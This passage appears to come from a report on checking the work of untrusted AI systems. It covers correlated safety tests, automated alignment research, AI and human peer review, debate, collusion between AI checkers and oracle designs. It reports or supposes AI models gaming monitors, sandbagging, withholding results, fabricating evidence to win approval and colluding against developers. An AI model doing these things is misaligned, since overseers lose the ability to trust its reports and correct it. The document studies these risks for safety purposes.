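Each pass doubles the odds that the AI is safe. If the tests are independent, the odds after ten passes are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. The chance that the AI is scheming is then 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%, and the developer might reasonably release it.

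Now suppose all ten tests rest on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the tests are useless and a schemer will pass every one. The chance that a schemer passes all ten is therefore:

0.9 × (1 ÷ 1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

A safe AI passes all ten whether or not the assumption is true. Since the developer started from even odds, the chance that an AI with ten passes is scheming is:

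0.101 ÷ (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9%

That is more than 90 times the risk the developer calculated. A reviewer could check every line of the ten papers and find no error, because the AI did pass each test.

The next table shows what happens if the developer asks for more papers or for different ones.

| What the tests rest on | Chance of scheming after 10 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
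| One assumption with a 10% chance of being false | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| One assumption with a 1% chance of being false | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Two unrelated assumptions, each behind half the tests and each with a 10% chance of being false | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Ten more papers that rely on the same assumption would hardly reduce the risk. The developer would reduce it much more by investigating that assumption, or by replacing half the tests with ones that don't depend on it.

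To do either, the developer has to know what the assumption is. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that ten papers might all assume a theory called the persona selection model, which treats an AI's behavior as that of a character it learned to play in training. A careful reader could find that connection, but others may be impossible to see in advance. For example, if the new AI has learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail together. The developer could ask an AI to pick out the few papers that matter most, which would leave fewer connections to find, but the developer would then be trusting the AI to choose well.

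A thousand copies of one AI have the same training and may share the same blind spots. Human scientists also share assumptions, as physicists once did about the ether, but different laboratories employ people with different training, and some of them want to prove the others wrong. A confined superintelligence is in effect a single author, so a developer should be cautious about treating its papers as independent opinions.

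### What automated researchers have managed so far

AI has already done useful alignment research on problems where a score measures progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic that used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, flattery, making things up and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

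Five copies of Claude worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behavior the method had closed. It was zero if the model didn't improve on every test, so a method couldn't score well by doing very well on just one.

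The researchers also kept one test for each problem hidden from Claude. On all ten problems, the best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test too. The methods they selected for further study worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When Claude had only one test to improve, however, the gains didn't carry over to other tests, though someone who had only that test would have thought the method worked.

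Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, Claude's best method beat the best human idea, passing it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while Claude's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But Claude cost about $4 an hour and the humans $150, so a developer may not care much whether the comparison was fair.

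The monitoring system also caught Claude cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most were unchanged methods that Claude resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score, but in a few cases it disguised a forbidden step to get it past an automated reviewer. None of the 39 became the winning method. The monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, may have missed some attempts. Chen and colleagues say that their AIs weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that others might.

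In another experiment, a weaker AI helped to align a stronger one, which is much closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticize. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the audit covered only the ten problems that Sonnet was trying to fix, so the result doesn't show that the model was nearly as well aligned overall as the released version. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that their method can't address a failure that is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it.

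Open-ended research has gone much less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was on a topic close to alignment: the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data differ from what it has seen. Claude had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

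Reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. Claude had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with ideas much like the human authors'. But it dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In the paper on tables, it tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded from their failure that no such signal would work. A reviewer called this "a huge leap".

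Claude also made poor use of criticism. It could ask other AIs to review its drafts, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. But they listed the fatal problems among minor ones, and Claude responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good these AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.

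This study is small and covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same faults, but developers have released stronger models since. The experts easily saw that the work was poor, which is encouraging for checking, but they had spent months on the same questions and Claude wasn't trying to fool them. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors did not reliably tell sabotaged safety research from honest work.

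### Useful enough to help, weak enough to check

Leike and Carlsmith can reply that they propose to judge the work of an AI about as good as the best human researchers, not work far beyond human ability. Those researchers already judge one another's papers. There may be a range of ability in which an AI can do valuable research but can't get bad research past experts who are looking for it.

Supporters of this idea sometimes imagine asking a confined AI for the alignment textbook that ten of the world's best mathematicians would write in 20 years. Experts would check it. Great mathematicians aren't usually great con artists, and humans have had far more practice at resisting lies than at doing advanced mathematics. An AI that improved steadily at everything might therefore overtake people at mathematics well before it could deceive them. The operators could also erase its memory, ask for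 the textbook again and compare the versions.

Critics doubt that the gap between the two abilities can stay so wide in this subject. Much alignment research is about how an AI might deceive its overseers, so an AI that is good at the research will know a lot about deception. The textbook would also contain many judgements about what to prove and why it matters, and those are harder to check than the proofs. Comparing two versions helps less than it seems to, because two copies of the same AI might choose the same flaw without communicating. AI has also already beaten elite debaters at changing people's minds, which suggests that people's resistance to persuasion may not last.

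It is also hard to know how capable the AI is. A scheming AI could deliberately underperform so that its operators think it is still within the safe range. It could also hand over correct but unimportant results and withhold the important ones. Checking wouldn't reveal this, since every result the operators received would be correct. Carlsmith thinks that getting top-quality research out of a schemer would be "quite scary" and would probably require very strong ways of judging the work.

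For research with a measurable result, there is almost certainly a range of capability in which an AI is useful and its work can be checked, because Anthropic's automated researchers are in it. It is much less clear whether this range extends to conceptual work. A confined superintelligence is by definition far above the range. Asking it for easier work doesn't make it less able to deceive, though a sufficiently strict test can still protect the people who asked.

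### Using checkable research to improve the checks

Carlsmith's main reason for optimism is that the easier kinds of research could help with the hardest kind. He is cautiously hopeful that people can use mostly the kinds of experiments they already do to build an AI that matches top human researchers. Large numbers of automated researchers could then run experiments on ways of checking work, such as debates between AIs or splitting one hard judgement into several easier ones.

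For example, researchers could train an AI without showing it the latest results in string theory, then ask physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well, to use the AI to work out those results. String theorists already know the answers, so they could check which ways of working with the AI led the physicists to the right ones. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and measure whether a new method helps those readers. For predictions, they could ask an AI about events that happened after its training data ended.

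These experiments would turn part of a fuzzy problem into normal science. A checking method that failed on string theory would be a poor choice for assessing safety, and learning that early would be very useful. Carlsmith also wants to study the AIs themselves, so that people have some reason to trust work they can't judge directly.

The experiments can only use questions that somebody can already answer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training has the same limit, since nobody can directly measure whether success on easier tasks carries over to a task that nobody can score. A method might help physicists with string theory but fail to establish whether a new AI is scheming, and how similar the two problems are is another fuzzy judgement. Carlsmith himself doubts that a large team of untrained people could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if they divided up the work and listened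 to AIs debate it. Experts may be equally unable to evaluate the work of a superintelligence.

### The lack of an outside measure

Another objection to the whole plan is that developers have only human judgement to assess whether their alignment research is succeeding. Capability research has many outside measures. Developers can measure whether a program runs faster, and a company that overrates its product will find out when customers stop paying for it. The corresponding test for alignment is whether a powerful AI behaves well when it could get away with behaving badly, and the result may come too late to use.

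Some critics conclude that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however much effort developers put into alignment. If they are right, AI labor will make systems more powerful faster than it makes them safe. Chen and colleagues have a related worry about their own method, which relied on tests that took minutes. More serious failures might appear only when an AI works on something for days. If so, they fear that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

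Capability research has fuzzy problems too, which Carlsmith finds somewhat reassuring. An AI that flatters its users can give a company a bad plan for building better AI, and companies also want help with business strategy and new medicines, which are hard to judge quickly, so they have strong commercial reasons to find better ways of checking such work. But he thinks the solutions might come too late, and that mistakes in alignment do more harm. If a bug ruins a training run, the company loses some money and tries again, but if a flawed safety assessment leads it to release a dangerous AI, it may not get another chance.

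Critics also say that a developer who can't solve alignment has little reason to be confident that an untested method will. Carlsmith accepts that automated alignment research could fail in many ways. He also wants developers to slow down to give the work time to succeed, but doesn't think anyone should count on a long pause.

Alignment research does get some outside evidence, so the objection goes too far if it means there is none. Millions of people use AI systems and complain when the systems lie. OpenAI learned something about its models' alignment when the models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which nobody had planned as a test. As long as AI systems are too weak to do lasting damage, developers can learn from such failures much as other engineers do, by finding the cause and trying again.

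At some point a developer will build the first AI whose failure the developer can't undo. All the evidence from other AIs will come from weaker ones, and the developer will have to judge how far it applies to the new one. If the new AI is scheming, it may behave well in every test for as long as the developer can still correct it.

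## How well people and AI assistants find errors in work they did not produce

A developer that can't rely on a new AI's good behavior in tests depends on somebody noticing errors in the research behind it. Scientific journals depend on reviewers in much the same way. Researchers have tested reviewers by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers report.

### What human reviewers miss

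In 1998 Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight, and according to *The Peer Review Process*, nobody found more than five. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers or making reviewers sign their reports didn't change the number of weaknesses they found.

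The count may understate what the reviewers noticed. One later wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws in the review and offered to look for more if the editors wanted them. Stopping there is sensible if the editors only have to decide whether to reject a paper, but much riskier if a government plans to fix the flaws its reviewers list and then go ahead.

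In a larger experiment ten years later, described in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers at the medical journal BMJ three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers had training after the first paper, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but the training had only a slight effect. A Cochrane review of ten studies also concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

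Reviewers found about three errors on average, but individual results varied a lot. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that in an experiment with nine planted errors, nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none.

The error that Schroter and colleagues' reviewers caught most often was a major one, biased randomization, meaning that the researchers hadn't really assigned patients to treatments by chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it.

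Editors usually have more than one reviewer check a paper. If each reviewer found a random 30% of the errors, three reviewers together would miss about 34% (0.7³) and ten would miss about 3%. But some errors are much harder to see than others. If half the errors are of a kind that no reviewer thinks to look for, a hundred reviewers will miss that half.

### What AI reviewers find

AI reviewers have improved quickly. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* describes an early test in which GPT-4 found 7 of 13 planted errors, about as many as human reviewers did. Real errors were harder to find in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them. Only 6% of the errors it reported matched one on the list,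 so a reader would have had to check about 16 reported errors for each confirmed one.

Newer models do far better on planted errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 AI systems on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on 30 papers with 357 planted errors, ranging from typos to abstracts that contradicted the rest of the paper. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight subject areas, from econometrics to genomics.

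| Study | Reviewers | Known errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 people | 8 planted in a medical paper | 25% on average |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 people at the start | 9 major ones planted in each of three papers | 29% to 33% on average |
| Son and colleagues | Best of 10 AI models | 91 real ones, several fields | 21% |
| Litvak | Best of 11 AI systems | 100 planted, psychology | 71% |
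| Zubeldia and colleagues | Best of 12 AI systems | 177 planted, astrophysics | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Best of 11 AI systems | 180 planted, machine learning | 81% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Best AI system | Planted, eight subject areas | 72% |

The human experiments used different papers and different errors, and the table compares the average person with the best AI system, so these figures don't show that AI reviewers are more than twice as good as people. Results also varied widely between AI systems given the same one-sentence prompt. GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which may well find more.

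Seven of Litvak's 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. For one of them, he had deleted a paper's statement that it reported everything the authors measured, along with the details of the plan they had registered before the study. Without those, a reader can't rule out that the authors measured many things and published only the ones that worked. A gas plan that never mentions the frozen harbor has the same kind of flaw.

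A reviewer that complains about everything will find every error, so false alarms matter too. Zubeldia and colleagues checked the systems' complaints about papers in which they had planted no errors, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Other models have done much worse. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether published articles contained "clear errors", and all three said that most did. When Nguyen and colleagues let the public use one of their review systems, users liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them. Their complaints were mostly about false alarms and nitpicking.

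False alarms are hard to count in reviews of published papers, because some of the reported errors are real. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 published AI papers and reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most often in the mathematics.

The people who planted the errors in the table wanted to measure reviewers, not get past them. An untrusted AI could choose errors that reviewers tend to overlook, or write the paper in a way that misleads an AI reviewer. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested deliberate manipulation and found that AI review systems, including the one its authors built, often struggled against it. A 71% success rate on planted errors is therefore good evidence of how well reviewers catch honest mistakes, but weak evidence of how well they would catch sabotage.

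### Criticism, smaller questions and debate

Using an AI reviewer is one form of scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Other forms include dividing the work into smaller questions and having two AIs argue about it.

In a hypothetical case, a confined AI has written a 300-page report for a health minister. The report claims that closing small maternity wards saves babies' lives. Its evidence is that, in one region, 80 newborns died in hospital in the year before the small wards closed and 64 in the year after. Some of the minister's officials dispute the claim, but nobody has time to go through the records.

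The minister could ask an AI critic to list the report's flaws. The critic might point out that the region also hired more midwives that year, that a chart has the wrong label, and that a footnote on page 212 excludes babies who died on the way to hospital. An official can read the footnote in a minute, although she might never have found it herself. But she can't tell whether the list is complete, and she may waste an afternoon on a flaw that doesn't exist.

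William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read an AI's criticism. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. For naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred its criticism to that of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported some bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

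The minister could instead split the question into parts, a method called decomposition. She might ask one assistant whether hospital deaths really fell from 80 to 64, another whether deaths outside hospital changed, and a third whether anything else happened that year. Each assistant needs to read only a few pages, and an official then puts the answers together. But if the split leaves out an important question, such as the one about deaths outside hospital, the conclusion can be wrong even when every answer is correct.

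Splitting up the reading seems to help AI reviewers. Nguyen and colleagues tested a system that reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. It found 68% of the planted flaws in reasoning, compared with 37% when a model read the whole paper at once. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a paper by theme and spends more computing power on the harder parts. It found 26 of 29 real errors in mathematics and computer science, taken from the collection by Son and colleagues. The same model found 16 in a single reading.

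These results aren't directly comparable with o3's 21%, because Google's researchers tested only one kind of error and matched answers to the list more leniently. Newer models' training data may also have included some of the authors' corrections. When Google offered earlier versions of the tool to researchers before two conferences, more than 90% of survey respondents found it mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other considered its comments mostly or entirely factual.

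An AI reviewer can also find an error and then lose it when combining its results. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems built on small or openly available models on 115 papers, each with one error planted in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system caught 27%. It had recorded some of the errors it missed in its notes but left them out of the final review.

In a debate, the minister would have two AIs argue about the claim while an official judges. The defender says that closing the wards saved lives, because deaths fell from 80 to 64. The critic says that this leaves out babies who died on the way to hospital, and quotes the footnote. The defender replies that such deaths are rare, with only three in the year before the closures. The critic answers that there were 19 in the year after. The official looks up that number and adds 80 + 3 for the year before and 64 + 19 for the year after.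 Both come to 83, so the closures saved nobody. She has judged the claim by checking a footnote and a number, without going through the thousands of records it rested on.

### Why honesty is supposed to win

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs argue before a judge, as a safety method. Their central hope was that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent under attack and an honest opponent needs to expose only one false statement that the judge can check. If so, AIs that are trying to win should learn that honesty is the best strategy.

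They supported this with an argument from computer science. A judge who can only check a finished solution can handle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. It includes many questions about who wins a board game. A judge who knows only the rules couldn't work out who should win from a complicated position, but she could watch two perfect players finish the game and see who won.

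Debate can also shorten the search for an error. If a report's conclusion depends on 1,024 claims and one is false, the critic can say which half contains it. The defender has to argue that every claim in that half is true, and the critic then divides it again. After ten rounds, one claim remains (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the judge checks only that claim.

The judge has to be right about the last claim in the debate, and the debaters have to be good enough to reach it. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where the judge finds one debater more likable. The experiments with elite debaters showed that people can be poor at noticing which side is making things up.

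### When nobody can find the false step

The ten-round search works only if the critic knows where the error is. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, described the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater can build an argument so large that the honest debater knows it must contain a mistake but can't find it.

A debater can know that an argument contains an error without being able to find it. For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number isn't prime, even though finding its factors may be far beyond any computer. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime because it has no factors in the first range of possible values, none in the second, and so on through a thousand ranges. The honest debater knows that at least one of those statements is false, but she can only guess which. The liar may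 not know either, in which case questioning him won't help.

In this case, the honest debater can win by showing the judge the quick test. There may be no such test for a claim about hospitals or the safety of a new AI. The maternity report might rest on a statistical model with a thousand adjustments, each of which looks reasonable. If the critic says the overall result must be wrong, the defender can reasonably ask which adjustment is faulty. A judge who rules against every critic who can't name the flaw will accept false conclusions, but a judge who rejects every long argument that a critic dislikes will reject true conclusions too.

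*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a way around this by changing the critic's task. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each smaller claim is true, not find the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

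Suppose an argument depends on 1,000 smaller claims all being true, but one is false and neither AI can find it. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 99.9%. To win, the prover has to show that one of those estimates is wrong, but it can't offer a better one because it doesn't know which claim is false. Since 1,000 estimates of 99.9% imply one expected error, the judge has no good reason to accept the conclusion, and a dishonest prover no longer gains by making the argument bigger.

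The estimates only have to be good enough that the prover can't distinguish them from the truth, so the estimator can do well without solving a problem that is too hard for both AIs.

The repair's drawback is that an honest prover with a correct argument of 1,000 necessary steps would face the same trouble, because doubts of 0.1% about each step could defeat the argument. The method therefore assumes that a true conclusion has a *stable* argument, one that still works if the estimates are slightly off. The argument that a bridge is safe might be stable if the design has large safety margins. A mathematical proof often isn't, because one false step can invalidate it, though people can check a proof in Lean instead.

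Nobody knows how often a stable argument exists for plans and alignment research. The argument for the gas plan may not be stable, because small errors in judging its 40 steps could change whether the government should go ahead. The proof also assumes that the prover and the estimator have roughly similar computing power and that people judge the smallest claims correctly. But even a small claim, such as "this test would reveal scheming", may be too vague for people to judge reliably.

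### Experiments with debate

In a 2024 test by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two AI debaters read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but could see which of the debaters' quotations appeared in it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help. AI judges weaker than the debaters reached 76%, up from 48%. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate.

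That year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of questions, including mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker AIs as judges. On every task, debate beat consultancy, in which the judge talks to one AI that may have been told to argue for the wrong answer. But when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate wasn't consistently better than having the judge answer alone. Much of debate's benefit in the story experiment may therefore come from giving judges information they couldn't otherwise get.

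A minister usually has access to the material in principle but no time to read it, so her situation is somewhere between those in the two experiments.

In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate helps people who already have opinions on the subject, using disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People judged the claims more accurately after hearing two AIs argue opposite sides than after talking to a single AI, by 4 to 10 percentage points depending on the topic. People with mainstream views gained most, but debate also helped sceptics. This task resembles judging policy advice more than answering questions about a story does, and the result suggests that a rival adviser gives some protection against a persuasive one. The gain was modest, though, and scientists already had good evidence on the claims.

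### Training an AI to satisfy its judge

Training meant to reward an AI for correct answers can also reward it for wrong answers that look correct. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, the standard way of making a chatbot more helpful. They then gave people three to ten minutes to check the models' answers to questions about a long text and the programs the models wrote. The training made people more likely to approve of the answers but didn't make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

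Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. On the reading questions, they learned to cherry-pick evidence or make it up. On the programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Bowkis and colleagues fear that something very similar could happen in alignment research, with training removing only the errors that reviewers can see.

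Training an AI to persuade seems to have a different effect when the AI faces an opponent. In a study published later the same month, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained AIs to win debates against copies of themselves, and judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. Judges did not become more accurate when the AIs were trained to persuade them with no opponent present. The reason may be that an opponent can expose the tricks that work on an unassisted reader. Both studies used questions with known answers, so the opponent always had something real to point to.

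In another 2024 OpenAI experiment, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker AI could check. People with limited time became better at checking the model's solutions when it was trying to help. But they became worse at checking solutions from the same kind of model when it was trying to get the checker to accept a wrong answer, which suggests that a dishonest model can also learn to write clearly.

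### When the AI is far ahead of its overseer

In most of these experiments, the judge was only somewhat weaker than the AIs. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied what happens as the gap grows. They compared ability using Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games for each loss.

One study measured how success changed with ability in four games where an overseer tries to stop an AI from getting away with something: a debate, a version of the party game Mafia, a search for a deliberate flaw in a program, and a game called Wargames. The study used those results to calculate how well a chain of overseers would do. In the chain, people trust one AI to oversee a slightly stronger one, and if that goes well, the stronger one oversees the next.

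| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fell further with stronger systems. Debate did by far the best, which fits the hope that honesty has an advantage, but it still failed about half the time. The exact numbers depend on four simple games and on curves fitted to the results of existing models, so they aren't forecasts for superintelligence. Still, they give a reason to doubt that a method that works with a small gap will also work with a large one. A confined superintelligence might be much more than 400 points ahead of the people reading its answers.

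Almost all research on debate and criticism uses questions that someone already knows the answers to, because researchers need the answers to check whether the judge was right. But these questions also tend to have decisive evidence, such as a sentence in a story, a failing program or a step in a calculation. An honest debater can win by pointing the judge to that evidence.

Some parts of a strategic plan can't be checked against a record. A debate about whether the harbor freezes in February could end with an official checking last year's shipping records. But no such record shows whether the neighboring president will back down, so the judge would have to choose between two stories about him. Conceptual alignment research often has the same problem. The experiments therefore give fairly good reason to use AI critics and debate to check the facts in a plan or paper, but little evidence about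 whether these methods work on the forecasts and judgements that connect those facts.

### Whether one untrusted AI can check another

The AI critics discussed so far try to find errors. A developer with one untrusted AI will often have others like it, and may want to use them as critics.

Yudkowsky expects that using one AI to check another will fail if the AIs are sufficiently capable. Point 35 in MIRI's list describes a developer who asks one AI to check another AI's design for microscopic machines. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's is to fill it with paperclips. The checker gets no paperclips if it reports that the design is dangerous, but the designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify the commitment, both AIs do better by cooperating against the developer.

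An AI that designs something and an AI that checks the design may be able to cooperate without exchanging a message. Yudkowsky thinks that two very capable AIs could each work out what the other would do by reasoning about its code. In his simpler version, the designer hides code in the design for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. A superhuman checker could see this offer, but people couldn't.

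For this kind of bargain to work, each AI has to care about a distant payoff and guess that the other does too. The checker also has to recognize an offer that people can't see and have good grounds to believe it. Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences are excluded from the version with commitments because they couldn't verify the commitments. Current systems probably can't either. For a developer using today's AIs to check one another, ordinary mistakes are a much greater risk than secret bargains, though that may not stay true for a superintelligence.

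Two copies of one AI can also collude without either offering the other anything, because they have the same aims. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, explored this in 2023 with programming problems. One copy of GPT-4 tried to hide a flaw in a program, and another copy checked it. A weaker but trusted model could rewrite the suspicious parts before the checker saw them, to make it harder for one copy to signal to the other. The researchers could also mix in programs with flaws they had planted, to see whether the checker reported those.

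Planting flaws is a good way to catch a dishonest checker that is careless about which flaws it ignores. A checker that deliberately ignores one flaw in five at random has about a 99% chance of ignoring at least one of 20 planted flaws (1 − 0.8²⁰). But the operators would have trouble telling this from honest failure, because the best AI reviewers in the recent tests missed between 19% and 29% of planted errors with no known intent to deceive. A checker that can tell which flaws the operators planted could also report all of them and ignore a single real one.

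A second AI helps partly because it is different from the first. Litvak found that running the same model three times caught no additional errors, while pooling all 11 systems caught 93, compared with 71 for the best single system. Nguyen and colleagues got a smaller gain, from 72% to 83%, by pooling six models. Son and colleagues' older results fit this pattern less well, because o3 caught about twice as many errors in four attempts as in one. A developer should still expect more from a critic built by another company than from another copy of the AI that wrote the report.

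More critics also produce more false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of finding the critical one. Someone who runs it ten times has to check about 100 issues, of which on average one is the critical issue. A hostile author can argue that this issue is another false alarm.

The developer can avoid the risk of collusion by using a critic that it already trusts, which has no reason to help the author hide a flaw. Today that critic is usually a weaker AI, because people understand weaker systems better and have used them for longer. But the more capable the author is than the critic, the less likely the critic is to find a flaw.

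## Limiting what the AI may say

Operators who can't count on a critic to find a hidden flaw can try to give the AI less room to hide one. Several proposals restrict what a confined AI may answer, or change what it gains by answering. The government that needs a plan for a winter without its neighbor's gas is a useful test of these proposals, because a restriction can make the AI safer and still leave the government without a plan.

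### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two designs for an oracle of unlimited intelligence. It assumes that the oracle is perfectly confined, but that at least one answer would eventually lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would find that answer and give it.

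Their counterfactual oracle has no motive to do so. Suppose the government asks what gas will cost in January, and a random device hides the answer from everyone 1% of the time. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. In the other 99% of cases, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do officials read its answer. After an erasure, an automated system waits until January, looks up the price and rewards the oracle according to this rule:

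reward = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true price, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that gives an honest estimate the highest average score. One such rule is −(F − o)². If the price is equally likely to be 40 or 60 euros, the oracle loses 100 points either way by answering 50. If it answers 40, it loses either nothing or 400 points, which is 200 on average. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it is rewarded only when no one reads its answer.

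The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies whose investors and customers reacted to its published forecasts. A company that would have made a profit of 6 without a published forecast made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased before anyone read them, but not when they were published. Such an oracle would forecast February's temperatures well, because they don't depend on what officials read, but would be worse at forecasting a price that might jump when the forecast came out.

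After an erasure, officials have to manage without an answer. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first might predict a world in which people act on the second one's answer.

The design fails if the government asks for a plan. The automated system can score a plan only by its results, so after an erasure something would have to carry out a plan that nobody had read. A machine might be able to do this, but the AI would then be running the country's gas supply, and it could again gain by choosing an answer for its effects. Armstrong and O'Rourke note a similar limit in medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work gets a useful answer only if researchers test the treatment after an erasure.

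The government could instead ask for forecasts about its own plans. Officials might write 20 plans and ask how much gas would be left on 1 March under each. After an erasure, the government would carry out one of the 20 at random, and the system would score the forecast for that plan. Otherwise, officials would read all 20 forecasts and choose a plan. A 1% chance of following a random plan may be acceptable in return for honest forecasts, if all 20 plans are tolerable. But the neighbor may react differently to a government it knows is taking advice from a superintelligence, and officials still have to think of the plans themselves.

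The reward rule also works only if the AI wants the reward its designers chose. An untrusted AI might care more about what people do after reading its answers, in which case the rule gives it no reason to be honest.

### Choosing from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits what the AI can say, which gives some protection whatever the AI's goals are. Officials write a list of permitted answers, leave out any that might lead to the AI's release, and let the AI choose one.

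The information in an answer can be measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Choosing one of 20 plans conveys about 4.3 bits, because 2^4.3 is about 20. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter, since readers can guess many letters from those before them. A written plan of 1,000 words has around 6,000 characters, so it carries about 6,000 bits, or nearly 1,400 times as much as the choice.

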